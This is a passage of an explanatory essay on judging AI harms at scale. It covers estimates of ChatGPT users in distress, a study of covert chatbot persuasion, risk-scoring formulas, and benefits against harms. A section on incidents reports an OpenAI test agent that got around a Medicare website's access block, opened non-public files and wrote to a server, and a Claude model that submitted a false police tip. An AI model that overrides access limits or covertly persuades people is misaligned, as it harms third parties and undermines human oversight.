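The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* gives the same numbers of people for the first two rows. OpenAI described these conversations as extremely rare, which is accurate as a share of the total but easy to misread when the total is so large. Some users show more than one sign, so adding up the rows would count some people twice. Multiplying a weekly figure by 52 would not give a yearly one, since many of the same people may appear every week.

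OpenAI also warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved. Because these signs are so rare, even a low rate of false alarms can greatly inflate the estimate. Suppose 400,000 users really showed signs of psychosis or mania, and OpenAI's system found all of them but wrongly flagged one in 5,000 of everyone else. That would be about 160,000 false alarms, more than a quarter of the 560,000. Missed cases would lower the estimate.

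Even exact figures would not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Any group of 800 million people includes many who are psychotic or suicidal, and some of them will talk to a chatbot about it. The chatbot may make some of them worse, help others and have no effect on the rest. To separate these effects, researchers would need to know how similar people fared without using the chatbot.

A randomised experiment could provide that comparison, but it would have to be very large. In a study of 3,000 people, only about two would be expected to show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week.

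OpenAI has more direct control over how ChatGPT responds. The company estimated that an update had cut the rate of unsatisfactory responses about suicide and self-harm by 65%, but did not give the rate itself. A 65% reduction could be a drop from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of the 1.2 million people had one such conversation a week, the first drop would leave 42,000 unsatisfactory responses a week and the second 4,200.

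OpenAI's test results can't fill this gap. The updated model met the company's standards in 91% of its test conversations about suicide and self-harm, but OpenAI had chosen those conversations because they were difficult. Clinicians also agreed on what counted as a good response only 71% to 77% of the time.

Lawsuits can provide evidence about what happened to an individual user, which OpenAI's percentages can't. The Australian Psychological Society mentions one family's allegation that ChatGPT guided a teenager to take his own life. A court can examine the whole conversation and decide whether the company was responsible for that death, but it can't tell from one case how many similar deaths there are.

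### A small average effect on political opinion

Opinion is easier to study with an experiment because it can be measured in everyone in the sample. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

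Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

If covert persuasion changed the minds of 1% of a billion users, it would affect 10 million people. But the chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed, so the effects on a vote would partly cancel out. A developer or government that wanted to influence a vote would instead push everyone the same way. In an evenly divided electorate of 100 million, changing the minds of 1% of one side would move 500,000 people and create a gap of 1 million votes. That could decide a very close referendum, if the effect carried over from attitudes to votes.

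The effect is also too small for a study of this size to measure precisely. If the three groups were the same size, a simple comparison of two averages would have a margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations. Researchers can narrow this by adjusting for people's earlier views. Without that adjustment, they would need about 14,000 people per group to detect an effect of 0.034 standard deviations reliably.

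Open persuasion has a much larger effect on each person. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) reports that AI systems in a UK AI Security Institute study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), moved people's views about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. Tadepalli argues that there is still no evidence that such persuasion works outside studies.

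Velez and colleagues suggest that experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy because they assign people to openly persuasive conversations, which chatbots cannot force people to have. With a billion users, however, even a small participation rate could matter. If about 5% of them had one openly persuasive conversation, the total persuasive effect would match that of covert persuasion aimed at all of them.

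### What a simple total leaves out

Multiplying an average risk by the number of users gives the expected amount of harm, but not how that harm is distributed.

**Failures that happen together.** Suppose 10,000 clinics each use their own dosing guide, and each guide has a 1% chance of containing a dangerous error in a given year. About 100 clinics will have a faulty guide each year. If all the clinics instead rely on one AI model with the same 1% chance of error, all 10,000 will be affected at once, on average in one year out of 100. The expected number of affected clinics is 100 a year in both cases, but 10,000 clinics failing together could overwhelm hospitals. However, the developer of a shared model can correct every clinic's advice at once, if someone notices the error.

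Engineers normally estimate the chance of such a failure from the failure rates of a system's parts. Wisakanto and colleagues explain that this works for a power grid, where engineers can combine the rates for generators, transformers and breakers. But a neural network does not divide into parts with known failure rates, and an AI system may fail in ways its designers never considered.

A model may encourage someone's delusion a little in each of 200 conversations without any single reply looking dangerous. Williams and colleagues checked only the model's final reply in each conversation, so their method could miss this kind of harm. Counting messages rather than users can also make the problem look smaller. In OpenAI's data, the share of users who show signs of psychosis or mania is seven times the share of messages that do. OpenAI tests long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and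 estimates that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in a difficult set of them.

**Unequal exposure.** The health assistant's 1,000 deaths could all occur among a million vulnerable users, each with a 1 in 1,000 risk, with no risk to anyone else. The average risk across a billion users would still be 1 in a million, but each vulnerable user would face a risk ten times HSE's upper limit for a member of the public. A developer that checked only the average would classify an intolerable risk as broadly acceptable.

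### Combining different kinds of hazard

A widely used assistant may also give wrong medical advice, leak private information and treat some groups unfairly. Judging it as a whole means combining harms that have no common unit.

Governments and research institutes have published AI assessment frameworks that cover several such risks, but few explain how to combine the risks into one score. Those that give a formula may take the highest score, average the scores, or add some and subtract others. The choice of formula can change which of two systems rates as riskier, as in this invented comparison with scores from 1 (low risk) to 5 (high).

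| System | Physical safety | Privacy | Fairness | Transparency | Highest score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

System A is worse under the first rule and better under the second. Taking the average lets a good privacy score offset a serious danger to users' lives. Taking the highest score prevents that but ignores how many risks reach that level, as do the summaries that Wisakanto and colleagues use.

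The scores are also doubtful. Assessors often assign a number to a description such as "moderate impact". If a minor impact scores 1 and a moderate one scores 2, a formula that adds scores treats two minor impacts as equal to one moderate impact, whether or not anyone believes they are. The published formulas also use the same weights for every application, though a lack of explanation matters more in a tool that diagnoses strokes than in one that estimates how long a car will take to charge.

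One solution is to have specialists in each field set the weights for particular uses, and to require developers to justify any departure from them. This would make medical systems easier to compare, but it would be less useful for a general-purpose assistant, which might give medical advice, write software and help with homework.

#### When one risk is unacceptable

A system with one unacceptable risk and many acceptable ones fails under the rule that takes the highest score. It also fails under Article 9 of the EU's AI Act, which requires both the risk from each hazard and the total risk to be acceptable. It might pass if the scores were averaged.

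The answer also depends on how strictly someone defines "unacceptable". Ziosi and colleagues give "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a safety goal. A small medical device might meet that goal, but an assistant that answers health questions for a billion people almost certainly would not, even if it prevented far more deaths than it caused.

A system judged unacceptable need not be withdrawn entirely. If the health assistant's dosing advice were the problem, its developer could block questions about doses and keep the rest. This works only if the developer can reliably separate the dangerous function from the others. If users could easily get around the block, the risk would still count against the whole system.

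### Incidents with minor effects

Officials sometimes find an incident unacceptable even when it does little damage. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) was researching Australian spending on medicines in an internal test. When a Medicare statistics website blocked its access to some information, the agent got around the restrictions.

According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, the agent opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. The website held statistics on health care use, not patients' records. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that investigators had found no wider damage to the network. The Australian publication Information Age reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later described the direct effects as minor but the incident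 as "completely unacceptable".

The breach happened on 18 June. OpenAI discovered it on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, in an email to a public mailbox. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports officials' anger at the delay. Albanese also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion.

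In a second, even milder case, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website in July 2026. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the tip ended up in spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". In October, Anthropic disclosed this and other unintended actions on real websites. It called the overall impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

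These officials were probably judging partly the risk of future harm, not just the harm already done. An agent that gets around a block on a statistics website might do the same on one that holds medical records. And if agents carried out a billion tasks a year and did something like this once in every 100,000, there would be 10,000 such incidents. The police can handle one false tip with almost no effort, but thousands could make real evidence hard to find.

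Other objections would apply even if nobody were hurt. Australia had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test and got nothing from it. Albanese stressed that the agent "didn't accept no for an answer". Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, suggested that policymakers first consider enforcing existing laws, including those against unauthorised access to computers.

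The delays were a separate failing, because until OpenAI reported the breach, Australian officials could not check the affected systems, warn other agencies or decide for themselves how serious it was. A developer that keeps quiet about an incident because it considers it minor makes that judgement on behalf of the people affected, who may know things the developer doesn't.

### Benefits at the same scale

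A large number of users multiplies benefits as well as harms. If the health assistant caused 1,000 deaths a year but saved 3,000 lives by persuading people with heart attacks to call an ambulance in time, withdrawing it would result in 2,000 more deaths a year. That is a strong reason to keep the assistant available, but not to leave its dosing errors uncorrected. If the developer could prevent 900 of the deaths without losing the benefit, the relevant comparison would be between the assistant with and without the fix.

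Benefits need the same quality of evidence as harms. A chatbot that talks with 1.2 million people about suicide each week may well save some of them, but the number of conversations doesn't show how many it saves or harms. If it helped 3% of them and made 1% worse, 36,000 people would be better off and 12,000 worse off. If those percentages were reversed, the chatbot would do more harm than good.

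Safeguards can also burden users at this scale. A warning that takes five seconds to dismiss would use up about 158 years of people's time if a billion users each saw it once. Someone who adds up every small harm would weigh that time against the lives the warning saved, while someone who thinks trivial inconveniences can never outweigh a death would ignore it. A developer can often avoid choosing between these views by showing the warning only to users who ask about doses.

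The benefits and harms may also fall on different people. Bengio and colleagues note that AI is already useful in health care, research and education, but that while more than half the population uses it in some countries, the rate is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. People who never use AI can still bear some of its risks. The agent that broke into the Medicare website was not working for Australian patients, but it would have exposed their records if the files had contained them.
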